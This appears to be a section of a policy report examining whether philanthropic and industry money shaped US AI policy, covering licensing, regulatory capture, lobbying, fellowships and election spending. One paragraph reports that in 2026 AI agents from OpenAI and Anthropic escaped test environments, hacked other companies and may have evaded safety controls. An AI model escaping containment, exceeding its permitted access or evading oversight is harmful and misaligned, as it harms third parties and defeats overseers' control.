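This example uses invented numbers to show where each is right. Suppose a license costs every developer $20 million a year in testing, security and lawyers, whatever its size. The table gives that cost as a share of each company's annual budget, first if every company needs a license and then if only those spending more than $100 million do.

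| Developer | Annual budget | No threshold | Threshold of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $10 billion | 0.2 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Small company | $20 million | 100 percent | Nothing |
| The small company after growing tenfold | $200 million | 10 percent | 10 percent |

Without a threshold, Raji is right, because the license would cost the small company its entire budget and the large one only a small share. A threshold removes that problem and makes Levine right about companies that stay small. But a company spending $95 million that wanted to spend $105 million would cross the threshold and have to find $30 million, $10 million for the expansion and $20 million for the license. Some companies would stop just below the threshold.

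The large company pays $20 million with or without a threshold. It gains only if the license keeps out competitors who would have taken more than $20 million a year of its profit. That is easy to imagine without a threshold, but with one it depends on how many would-be challengers give up when they reach it.

Levine's claim that start-ups would gain an advantage is doubtful, though. A licensing rule normally applies to particular models, so OpenAI could also sell its smaller models without a license. A start-up would avoid the cost of a license but wouldn't gain much of an advantage over OpenAI in the market where they compete.

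The threshold may also have to change over time. As training becomes more efficient, a developer with a modest budget can build a model that once required a huge budget. Regulators who care about dangerous abilities would then have to lower the threshold and regulate smaller companies too.

On the other hand, the cost of compliance is now a small obstacle at the frontier. Anthropic's share offering raised about $93.5 billion in total, and anyone who can pay for the computing power to compete with it can pay $20 million for a license. Delay and official discretion would matter more. If a regulator takes six months to approve a model, an established company can keep selling its previous one, but a newcomer may have nothing to sell. A hostile official could also refuse a license. A size threshold does not address either risk. Jack Clark's worry about "picking winners" fits these risks better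 than it fits the cost of compliance.

Licensing could favor large companies, although a high threshold would make the effect much smaller than Raji feared. There is no sign that licensing has enriched Anthropic's investors. Congress never passed Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework, and Anthropic's value rose without it. The export controls of June 2026 were probably the closest the United States has come to licensing, and they applied to Anthropic itself.

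### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic itself of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He was replying to an essay in which Clark described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" that people should fear enough to understand and tame. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports the exchange.

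Amodei answered with a blog post about Anthropic's cooperation with the Trump administration, such as an agreement worth up to $200 million that it had signed with the Pentagon that July. This addressed the suspicion that Anthropic was working against the president, but it had little to do with capture. More relevantly, he wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

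The exemption is a good reply to the claim about start-ups, except that some companies will outgrow it. The point about customers is weaker, because some start-ups are competitors instead. Anthropic could want a start-up that builds a legal research tool on Claude to thrive and one that trains a rival to Claude to fail.

Sacks was referring to a real policy dispute. In 2025, Congress considered a provision that would have effectively barred states from regulating AI. OpenAI and Google supported it because they feared a confusing mixture of state laws. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that waiting for Congress to act was too risky. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision that July, so opposition extended far beyond anyone Anthropic could have persuaded alone.

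The companies' disagreement counts against Sacks's theory. If state safety laws mostly protected large AI companies from small ones, OpenAI and Google should have welcomed them too. A more plausible version of the theory is that Anthropic already does much of the testing such laws require, so complying would cost it less than its large rivals. That would give Anthropic a commercial reason to support the laws, but any company that took safety seriously before its competitors did would have the same reason.

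Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks would also have to show that the laws hurt the public. He thinks they do, because they slow American companies while China advances. Anthropic thinks the risks justify the laws. Sacks can't settle that disagreement by accusing Anthropic of capture, and when he calls its warnings "fear-mongering," he assumes they are exaggerated.

### Where Anthropic and the funder's grantees disagree

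Grantees and Anthropic took opposite positions on licensing in 2023, which one would not expect if the grants were a way to promote Anthropic's interests. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*, Scharre argued for it at CNAS, and Jeff Alstott's draft plan proposed it, while Clark spoke against it. OpenAI's chief executive supported licensing too. So Raji had reason to think that funded experts were promoting a policy one leading company wanted, but that company was OpenAI, not Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested.

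They also differed over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. The center had been an Open Philanthropy grantee until its exit grant in October 2023. In July, Anthropic asked lawmakers to weaken the bill, in particular by removing a planned new agency and the state's power to act before a disaster happened. After lawmakers made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

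Safety groups and Anthropic were closer on the state-law moratorium, which the groups generally opposed, as did Anthropic. They have mostly been close on chip export controls too. This agreement is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because people who worry about catastrophe have their own reasons for both positions.

A critic could instead point to groups that do not get funding. PauseAI US campaigns to halt AI development, which would reduce the value of Anthropic's shares. Holly Elmore, who runs the group, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests," Transformer reports. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted a federal office with the power to block new models, also failed to find donors in 2025.

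These cases deserve more attention than the grants, because a funder can protect a company by ignoring its harshest critics. But a funder may also pass over a group because it thinks a campaign for a halt will fail or put off lawmakers. This funder also gave RAND tens of millions of dollars while RAND's researchers were arguing for licensing. To support Elmore's claim, one would want internal notes on rejected applications, or evidence that the funder tended to turn down otherwise strong groups once they threatened Anthropic's business.

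### How far this answers the question of private gain

From 2021 until the transfer in 2025, Moskovitz owned shares whose value could depend on policies his foundation was paying people to study and promote. This was a real conflict of interest, and his promise to give away the profits reduced it but didn't remove it. There is no evidence that he used grants to raise the share price. In the best-documented policy dispute of those years, over licensing, several of his grantees opposed the company he had invested in.

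Since the transfer, the funder has not stood to profit personally, but the charity's financial interest in Anthropic has probably grown to several times its earlier value. The founders' pledges could soon give many more groups the same interest.

Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving disclose less than they should. They publish many of their grants, but the public still can't see the size of the Anthropic stake, which charity holds it or whether that charity has sold any shares. They could easily publish all three facts.

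Muehlhauser's board seat and Matheny's trusteeship gave people close to the funder some authority over Anthropic. The commercial charge is about influence in the other direction. Supporting it would take evidence that Anthropic, or concern for the value of its shares, determined which experts got grants or what they recommended. The ties are a good reason to look for such evidence, but so far nobody has found any.

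## Whether catastrophic risk crowded out other AI concerns

The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian argued in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that on technology, "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention." If lawmakers use that shot on runaway AI, people rejected by biased hiring software may wait years for Congress to take up their problem.

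### The limited-attention argument

Venkatasubramanian is right only if Congress has a roughly fixed amount of time for AI, and discussion of catastrophic risk took up time that would otherwise have gone to present harms, not to unrelated subjects such as farm subsidies. The hearings that were not held would also have to have affected policy.

RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday replied that analysts "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. He is probably right about analysts, because a think tank with more money can hire more of them. But a Senate office may have only one person covering all of technology, and the Senate's time is limited.

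Another reply is that worry about one AI harm tends to increase worry about others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people should generally assume one AI worry doesn't distract from another. For example, a senator who learns that a company can't explain why its model helped someone design a weapon might also ask why another model rejected a job applicant. A House roundtable in April 2026 fits this view. Members discussed existential fears as well as their worries about government data in chatbots and pornographic deepfakes, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

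### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best direct test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, both political scientists, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in tone from affecting the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was and how much it would matter.

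The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could be chance once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

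In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same adjustment, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Ratings there rose by 0.11 points, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

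This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people dismiss bias or job loss, but it is much weaker evidence about legislators. A participant can give every danger a high rating, but a committee chair who schedules a hearing on one subject has to leave out another. The participants also read a few headlines once, while a senator may hear from the same adviser every day for a year. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes claimed only that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise notes that the experiments don't show how institutions set their agendas and spend their money.

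Warning about extinction may also be a poor way to win over the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, any crowding out is more likely to have happened through advisers and officials than through voters.

### What hearings and news stories covered

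Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, analyzed testimony from 28 congressional hearings on AI in 2023. Its *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) reports that lawmakers began the year playing deepfake audio clips and discussing a new federal agency, and ended it examining specific harms and remedies. One would expect the opposite trend if catastrophic risk had gradually crowded out other concerns. However, the group's members would prefer narrow rules to a new agency, so it had a reason to welcome this trend.

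Individual hearings suggest that present harms also compete with one another for attention. At the May 2023 Senate hearing where Sam Altman testified, election misinformation got most of the attention and algorithmic bias got very little, according to Last Week in AI's *Decoding the Discussion*. Existential risk came up much more in July, when Dario Amodei and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified. But senators also discussed privacy, misinformation and jobs at that hearing, according to *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) by the Center for AI Policy, which had every reason to stress existential risk.

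For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) read the transcripts of six hearings that the same subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She agrees with the critics that senators neglected present harms, but she blames optimism about AI more than fear of catastrophe. Witnesses from technology companies promised cures for cancer and help with climate change, called AI inevitable and warned against losing to China, and senators repeated these claims. Her reading identifies another way discrimination could have dropped off the agenda, but it can't rule out an effect from catastrophic risk, because she set out to study the industry's influence and did not count minutes per topic.

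Extinction doesn't appear to have dominated news coverage either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted 12,385 articles from six countries about AI's negative effects. In the American articles, 37 percent covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31 percent covered malicious use and 20 percent covered discrimination or toxic content. Another 20 percent covered AI safety failures, a category that includes unreliable chatbots as well as human extinction. The figures combine articles from January 2022 to October 2024, so they can't show whether coverage of discrimination fell after the extinction warnings of spring 2023.

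### Risks in 684 federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting what the federal government has written about AI. It covers 684 bills, laws, orders and other documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The table shows some of the results.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
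|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

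Privacy and fraud come up more often than dangerous capabilities do. Discrimination comes up less often, but almost as many documents cover it in detail as cover dangerous capabilities in detail. Fewer than 6 percent of the documents mention AI that pursues its own goals, the fear most distinctive of the donors' circle. Jobs and the environment get little attention, but national security seems more likely than extinction to have drawn attention away from them, since 415 of the documents mention it.

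These counts have serious limits. They combine laws with bills that never passed, and a minor clause on staff training counts as much as a presidential order. They leave out general civil rights and privacy laws, which also apply to AI. An AI model sorted documents collected by CSET, the think tank that Open Philanthropy built. Most importantly for this dispute, Hung and colleagues did not compare the years before and after 2023.

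### The 2023 executive order by subject

If catastrophic risk had crowded out other AI concerns, the effect would probably appear in Biden's 2023 executive order, since RAND helped draft part of it. The order has eight sections that give agencies substantial work.

| Section | Subject | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Powerful models, biological threats, cybersecurity, AI-made content | Catastrophic risk and security |
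| 5 | Research, skilled immigration, patents, competition | Innovation |
| 6 | Job loss and the treatment of workers | Present harms |
| 7 | Discrimination in policing, public benefits, hiring and housing | Present harms |
| 8 | Patients, passengers, students and consumers | Present harms |
| 9 | Privacy | Present harms |
| 10 | The government's own use of AI | Mostly present harms |
| 11 | Work with other countries | Mixed |

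Five sections of the order mainly concern present harms, and one, Section 4, mainly concerns catastrophic risk. Even Section 4 included a request that officials find ways to stop AI from producing sexual images of children. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of existential harm shifts legislative attention, but she welcomed the order as comprehensive.

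A critic could still object that Section 4 was stronger than Section 7. Section 4 required companies to report on their most powerful models, while Section 7 mostly directed agencies to write guidance, produce reports and enforce existing law. That difference is real, but the state of the law at the time offers an innocent explanation. Discrimination in hiring was already illegal whether or not an employer used software, whereas no law required a company to tell the government that it was training a dangerous model.

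### Laws enacted from 2023 to 2026

Laws are a better measure than speeches, because lawmakers have to agree on them. The next table sorts some of the main ones.

| Law | Enacted | Main concern | Central requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| State deepfake laws | 2023–2026, some earlier | Present harms | Bans or labels for fake sexual images or election material |
| Colorado AI Act | 2024 | Present harms | Precautions against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending |
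| Illinois HB 3773 | 2024 | Present harms | No discriminatory use of AI by employers |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Both | Rules for high-risk uses and for the most powerful models |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (Congress) | 2025 | Present harms | Removal of intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
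| California SB 243 | 2025 | Present harms | Safeguards for companion chatbots |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | 2026 | Present harms | No AI tools for making fake nude images of real people |

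Six of the ten rows concern present harms, three concern catastrophe and one concerns both. The ratio means little, since the first row represents dozens of laws and another author might choose a different ten. The order of events is more informative, because states were passing laws on deepfakes and discrimination in 2024, after the extinction warnings, and the first of the three catastrophic-risk laws came only in 2025. California's governor signed SB 53 and SB 243 about two weeks apart, so a legislature can evidently deal with both concerns in one year.

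The catastrophic-risk laws are also fairly modest. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act", November 2026). None of the three laws requires a license. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post, scored 21 laws, standards and company policies on how well they handle 29 risks, and the average was 0.64 out of 3. Economic and societal risks were covered worst, but the best coverage of risks from the most advanced models came from companies' voluntary policies, so there wasn't much binding law on catastrophic risk either.

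Governments have since delayed some rules aimed at AI's present harms. Colorado postponed its law after businesses objected. The EU amendment that banned nudification apps also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, until December 2027 or later ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," The National Law Review, July 2026). There is no sign that donors who worry about catastrophic risk asked for either delay.

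A list of laws omits those that were never written or passed. A critic might note that in 2024 California's legislature passed the catastrophic-risk bill SB 1047 but not AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by automated decision systems, and argue that SB 1047 may have made legislators less willing to pass other AI rules. But a similar discrimination bill had already failed in 2023, before SB 1047 existed. In Congress, a broad privacy bill with protections against discriminatory algorithms cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022 but never reached the floor. Congress was failing to pass such laws well before it began to discuss extinction, which makes it harder to blame the extinction debate for later failures.

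### Who spoke at the Senate's 2023 forums

In the fall of 2023, Senators Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young held nine private forums on AI. Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a Horizon fellow, so an agenda dominated by catastrophic risk would have supported the critics. The Senate AI Working Group's later roadmap lists the topics. One forum was about catastrophic risk, and five were mainly about AI's effects on people now: work; high-impact uses; elections; privacy and liability; and transparency and copyright.

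*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists the 17 guests at that forum, which was the eighth. Schumer began by asking each of them for a "p(doom)," their probability that AI ends in disaster, and a "p(hope)." The guests included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies existential risk. They also included Janet Haven of Data & Society, which studies technology's social effects, a representative of the AFL-CIO labor federation, and several investors and executives. Okezue Bell, who runs the nonprofit Fidutam, argued that discrimination and disinformation could grow into large-scale risks.

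At least two of the guests came from centers that Open Philanthropy had funded, CSET and Russell's center at Berkeley. But other guests put the risk at zero, and Russell told Miller that almost all of them had a financial interest in AI and that he was surprised they had been invited.

Civil rights groups were less well represented at the ninth forum, on national security. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice were the only two among 21 guests, most of whom came from technology and defense. Labor unions supplied 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven forums, and Deborah Raji attended the first. Present-harm advocates were therefore included, and where they were most outnumbered, it was by contractors and executives rather than by people worried about extinction.

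Access involves more than formal invitations. Representative Ted Lieu told Politico at the end of 2023 that very few of the tech-funded groups he heard from wanted him to regulate bias in facial recognition, and that he thought they should talk about such issues too. His remark, in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, is good evidence of what lobbyists worried about catastrophe were asking for, but weaker evidence that they kept anyone else away.

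### Money for groups that work on present harms

In the same article, Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, called the money for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided." Grants to individual groups support his claim. From 2019 to 2023, the Ford and MacArthur foundations together gave about $6.8 million to three of the best-known groups working on present harms: the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and the Distributed AI Research Institute. Open Philanthropy gave about $12.5 million to the Center for AI Safety alone.

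But funding for the smaller side grew. Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on rights, workers and democracy. In October 2025, a group that included some of the same foundations launched Humanity AI, with $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI in 2025, though much of that paid for technical research.

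Catastrophic risk does not appear to have taken money from other AI concerns, because the donors are different. Moskovitz would probably not have funded the Algorithmic Justice League if he had stopped worrying about extinction. Crowding out could still happen if researchers change subjects to get funding. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, told Politico that superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to describe issues as catastrophic to win Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first grant in 2016, and that the funder had not paid it to study existential risks.

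Connell describes a kind of pressure that a list of grants would not show. The account deserves more weight than general complaints about influence, but it is one person's recollection and concerns biosecurity. Researchers could test for the same pressure in AI by comparing what people published before and after their employers first received the money. Alexander Berger answered the wider complaint by saying that his organization's focus on catastrophe was not "a dismissal of all other research." That may be true of his intentions, but it doesn't establish how a large budget affects other people's choices.

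### Other reasons lawmakers worried about catastrophe

Lawmakers might have become interested in catastrophic risk without any grants, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly suggests that ChatGPT set off both the boom in AI investment and the fear about AI. If so, the fear that critics say fed the boom did not cause it.

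Scientists' warnings probably mattered too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, naming Hinton among the people whose worries about existential risk he thought Congress must not ignore.

Donors did pay to amplify some of these warnings. Open Philanthropy gave Russell's center $5.5 million in 2016 and $11 million later. Russell had already warned about advanced AI in 2014, before the first grant, though the money may have helped him spread the warning. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement to the European Parliament in September 2023. She could do so partly because Open Philanthropy had covered most of that center's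 costs.

The events of 2026 are easier to interpret. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of Congress responded in August with a letter to each company, one with 29 signatures and the other with 22. The members asked how the agents had escaped and whether the agents had evaded safety controls. By the fall, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* had credited such attacks with driving Congress's interest in AI. OpenAI itself emailed congressional offices on September 9, urging Congress to pass safety legislation.

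Explaining why lawmakers wrote those letters doesn't require a theory about grants. The incidents also count against Venkatasubramanian's prediction that Congress might have only one shot, since it was still paying attention three years later. He was more nearly right about legislation, because Congress has still passed no broad law on AI's present harms.

Donor-funded staff may still have affected how offices understood the hacks. One office might treat an escaped agent as a security lapse, another as a question of who pays for the damage, and a third as an early sign that humans could lose control. Researchers could test this by comparing the questions that offices with and without Horizon fellows asked the companies, if they also checked what each member had said about AI before the fellow arrived.

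## The same questions asked of industry money

AI companies help pay for congressional fellows, give to policy groups and employ lobbyists, and in 2026 they and their investors spent heavily on elections. The questions asked of Open Philanthropy's money apply to this money too. Industry money goes to both sides of the debate over AI safety laws, though. Anthropic pays to support candidates who want such laws, and so do some employees of companies whose leaders fund the other side.

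### Company money for Senate fellows

In October 2023, the month Politico reported on Horizon, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed six AI specialists in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied roughly 35 percent of the money, as Bordelon reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023). Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon. Two of the six went to Senators Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows. The others went to the Banking Committee and three other senators.

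The program was the idea of Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised Microsoft's chief executive and was also a strategic adviser to OpenAI. He suggested it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July, then wrote to friends who ran the companies. Mundie said he had acted entirely on his own initiative, and OpenAI said he had not acted on its behalf. He argued that lawmakers should hear from "the people who actually are doing the stuff." That is a good reason to invite a company's engineers to a briefing, but a weaker reason for the company to help pay someone who works in the senator's office.

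AAAS said the companies could not choose the fellows or the offices. On this point it compares well with Open Philanthropy, whose early calls for applicants asked for people who shared its priorities. AAAS had also been sending scientists into government for 50 years, mostly with public and foundation money, so it could have survived without the five companies. Still, two of the six fellows had worked for big technology firms.

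Tim Stretton, who had criticized Horizon's fellowships, criticized these too. He said most people would worry if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff on the Banking Committee. Few others in this dispute have applied the same standard to both kinds of funder.

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation was more open about its sponsors. It had technology fellows in two House offices, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank, thought this was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, said they had no role in choosing the fellows or where they worked. Graves objected even though the sponsors were public, so disclosure alone won't satisfy critics who think companies shouldn't pay for congressional staff at all.

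### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, is both a philanthropist and an AI investor. *The Real Brains Behind Biden's Science Office* (2022), a summary of Politico's reporting, reports that more than a dozen of his associates were in the 140-person White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. One of them worked there as an unpaid consultant for four months while Schmidt's philanthropic organization, Schmidt Futures, kept him on its payroll. The consultant left after ethics complaints.

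Schmidt Futures reportedly could not pay staff on loan directly because it was a limited liability company. It gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that placed and paid fellows. Senator Chuck Grassley (2023), an Iowa Republican, described the arrangement in a letter asking the science office for its records. According to the press reports he cited, Schmidt helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen Biden officials in this way. The program had more than 20 backers, but White House officials sometimes treated the federation and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable. In August 2021, one of them wrote that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for a former Biden adviser. After six weeks as a fellow, the adviser became the science office's acting chief of staff.

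The office's lawyers objected at the time, and its general counsel saw "significant" ethical concerns because Schmidt had financial interests in the subjects the office worked on. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) lists some of those interests, including Rebellion Defense, which develops AI for the military. Nobody has published a comparable warning from government lawyers about Moskovitz's money.

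Schmidt had also chaired a federal commission on AI whose members included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon. The commission recommended much more public spending on AI and later boasted that its work had inspired hundreds of bills. It opened its meetings and records only after Winters's organization, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, won a court order.

It is harder to show that paying for staff got Schmidt the policies he wanted. In October 2022, the science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which included protections against algorithmic discrimination. By then, according to Winters, a policy group that Schmidt funded had dismissed protective AI regulation as partly "virtue signaling." Senator Cruz's 2024 letter, released by the Senate Commerce Committee, has the same problem. Cruz cited Schmidt's funding as a sign of corporate influence, but in the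 same sentence complained about the office's "aggressive agenda" on discrimination, which an AI investor is unlikely to have paid for.

### Gifts to policy groups and trips for staff

American companies generally don't have to publish what they give to think tanks. *Hall of Mirrors* could trace only the grants that went through company foundations. Outsiders can add up Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND and CSET, but they can't do the same for Google's or Microsoft's gifts.

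Center Forward, a centrist advocacy group, doesn't disclose its donors, but Salesforce disclosed giving it $55,000 in 2025 and $70,000 in the first five months of 2026, as Shaw reported in *Dark Money Group Sends Staffers to Tech and Pharma HQs* (2026). That summer, Center Forward flew House aides to Seattle, where Salesforce executives briefed them on how Congress should regulate AI. Amazon, another donor, showed them its delivery drones.

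Congressional ethics rules require the sponsor of a trip like this to file a form, and Center Forward used it to explain why it had invited each person. It was evidently looking for staff close to the drafting of AI legislation. It chose an aide to Representative Lori Trahan for his "insights on negotiations" over rules for the most advanced AI. At the time, Trahan was working on a federal AI bill, and Congress was debating whether national rules should override state laws.

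Other groups do the same. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes a trip to Austin where a dozen aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) reports that another nonprofit, whose members include lobbyists for OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has taken aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. A few days of tours give a sponsor much less access than a year-long fellowship does. But the hosts are lobbying on the bills their guests are drafting, and the aides may not meet anyone who disagrees with the hosts.

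### What an "AI lobbying" total includes

The table shows what four companies spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. The figures come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

| Company | January–March | April–June | Half year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $13.1 million |
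| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | $6.5 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | Nearly $2 million | Over $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | $2.2 million |

Amazon spent $4.4 million on lobbying in the first quarter, and Microsoft spent $2.69 million in the second. Anthropic's spending has grown fastest. It spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $3.1 million over that whole year, then spent more than that in the first six months of 2026. Much of this lobbying was about the government's treatment of Anthropic itself, because the company was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and later the Commerce Department over export controls.

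Bloomberg's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026) puts all AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million. Totals like this can overstate spending on AI, because a company reports one sum for the quarter with a list of subjects and doesn't have to divide the sum among them. Meta's $5.99 million also covered online child safety, privacy and energy. If AI took up 25% of that work, Meta spent about $1.5 million on AI, but a total of every filing that mentions AI would include the full $5.99 million.

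Counting lobbyists causes a similar problem, because the count can't show how much time anyone spent on AI. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found that 3,570 people, about 26 percent of federal lobbyists, worked on AI in 2025. They counted anyone who mentioned AI, driverless vehicles or data centers in at least one filing, and they acknowledge that these lobbyists work on other issues too. Still, the number was 1,332 in 2022, so interest has clearly grown.

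Their most useful figure here is that 82 percent of the 6,110 pairings of a lobbyist with a client they counted in 2025 were for companies or trade associations. The other 18 percent were for unions, universities and advocacy groups of every kind. But the corporate share includes hospitals, retailers and Netflix, which mostly buy AI or worry about what it will do to them. These clients may disagree with OpenAI about who should pay when a model causes harm.

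The gap in lobbying spending is wide, even after generous allowances for overcounting. From late 2023 to early 2025, the Center for AI Policy spent about as much on lobbying as Meta now spends in a week.

### Election money on every side

Most of the election money went through super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on campaign advertising if they don't coordinate with candidates. A super PAC has to name its donors, but an advocacy nonprofit that gives to one usually doesn't have to name its own donors.

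The largest network, Leading the Future, wants a single national framework for AI in place of separate state laws. Its funders include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to The Next Web (2026). Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta funds super PACs in Texas and California, and that Meta and Google both back another that works on California's legislative races. A newer group, Innovation Council Action, supports candidates who oppose new AI rules. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, runs it, according to Enterprise DNA.

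On the other side, Public First Action supports candidates from both parties who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). Other groups and individuals worried about AI safety had spent $48 million by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The donors included researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, a safety group that Coefficient Giving funds. The Guardrails Alliance, a new group, had raised $11.7 million with backing from technology workers.

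| Group | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Over $140 million raised by April 2026 | One national framework, lighter rules |
| Innovation Council Action | Over $100 million planned | No new AI regulation |
| Public First Action | $80 million raised by the end of June 2026 | Stronger safeguards |
| Safety groups and individual donors | $48 million spent by mid-October 2026 | Stronger safeguards |

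The first figure comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and the third from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Adding up the column would be a mistake because the figures mix money raised, money planned for spending and money already spent, and the last two rows may overlap. American charities can't take part in election campaigns, so none of this should be Good Ventures' money.

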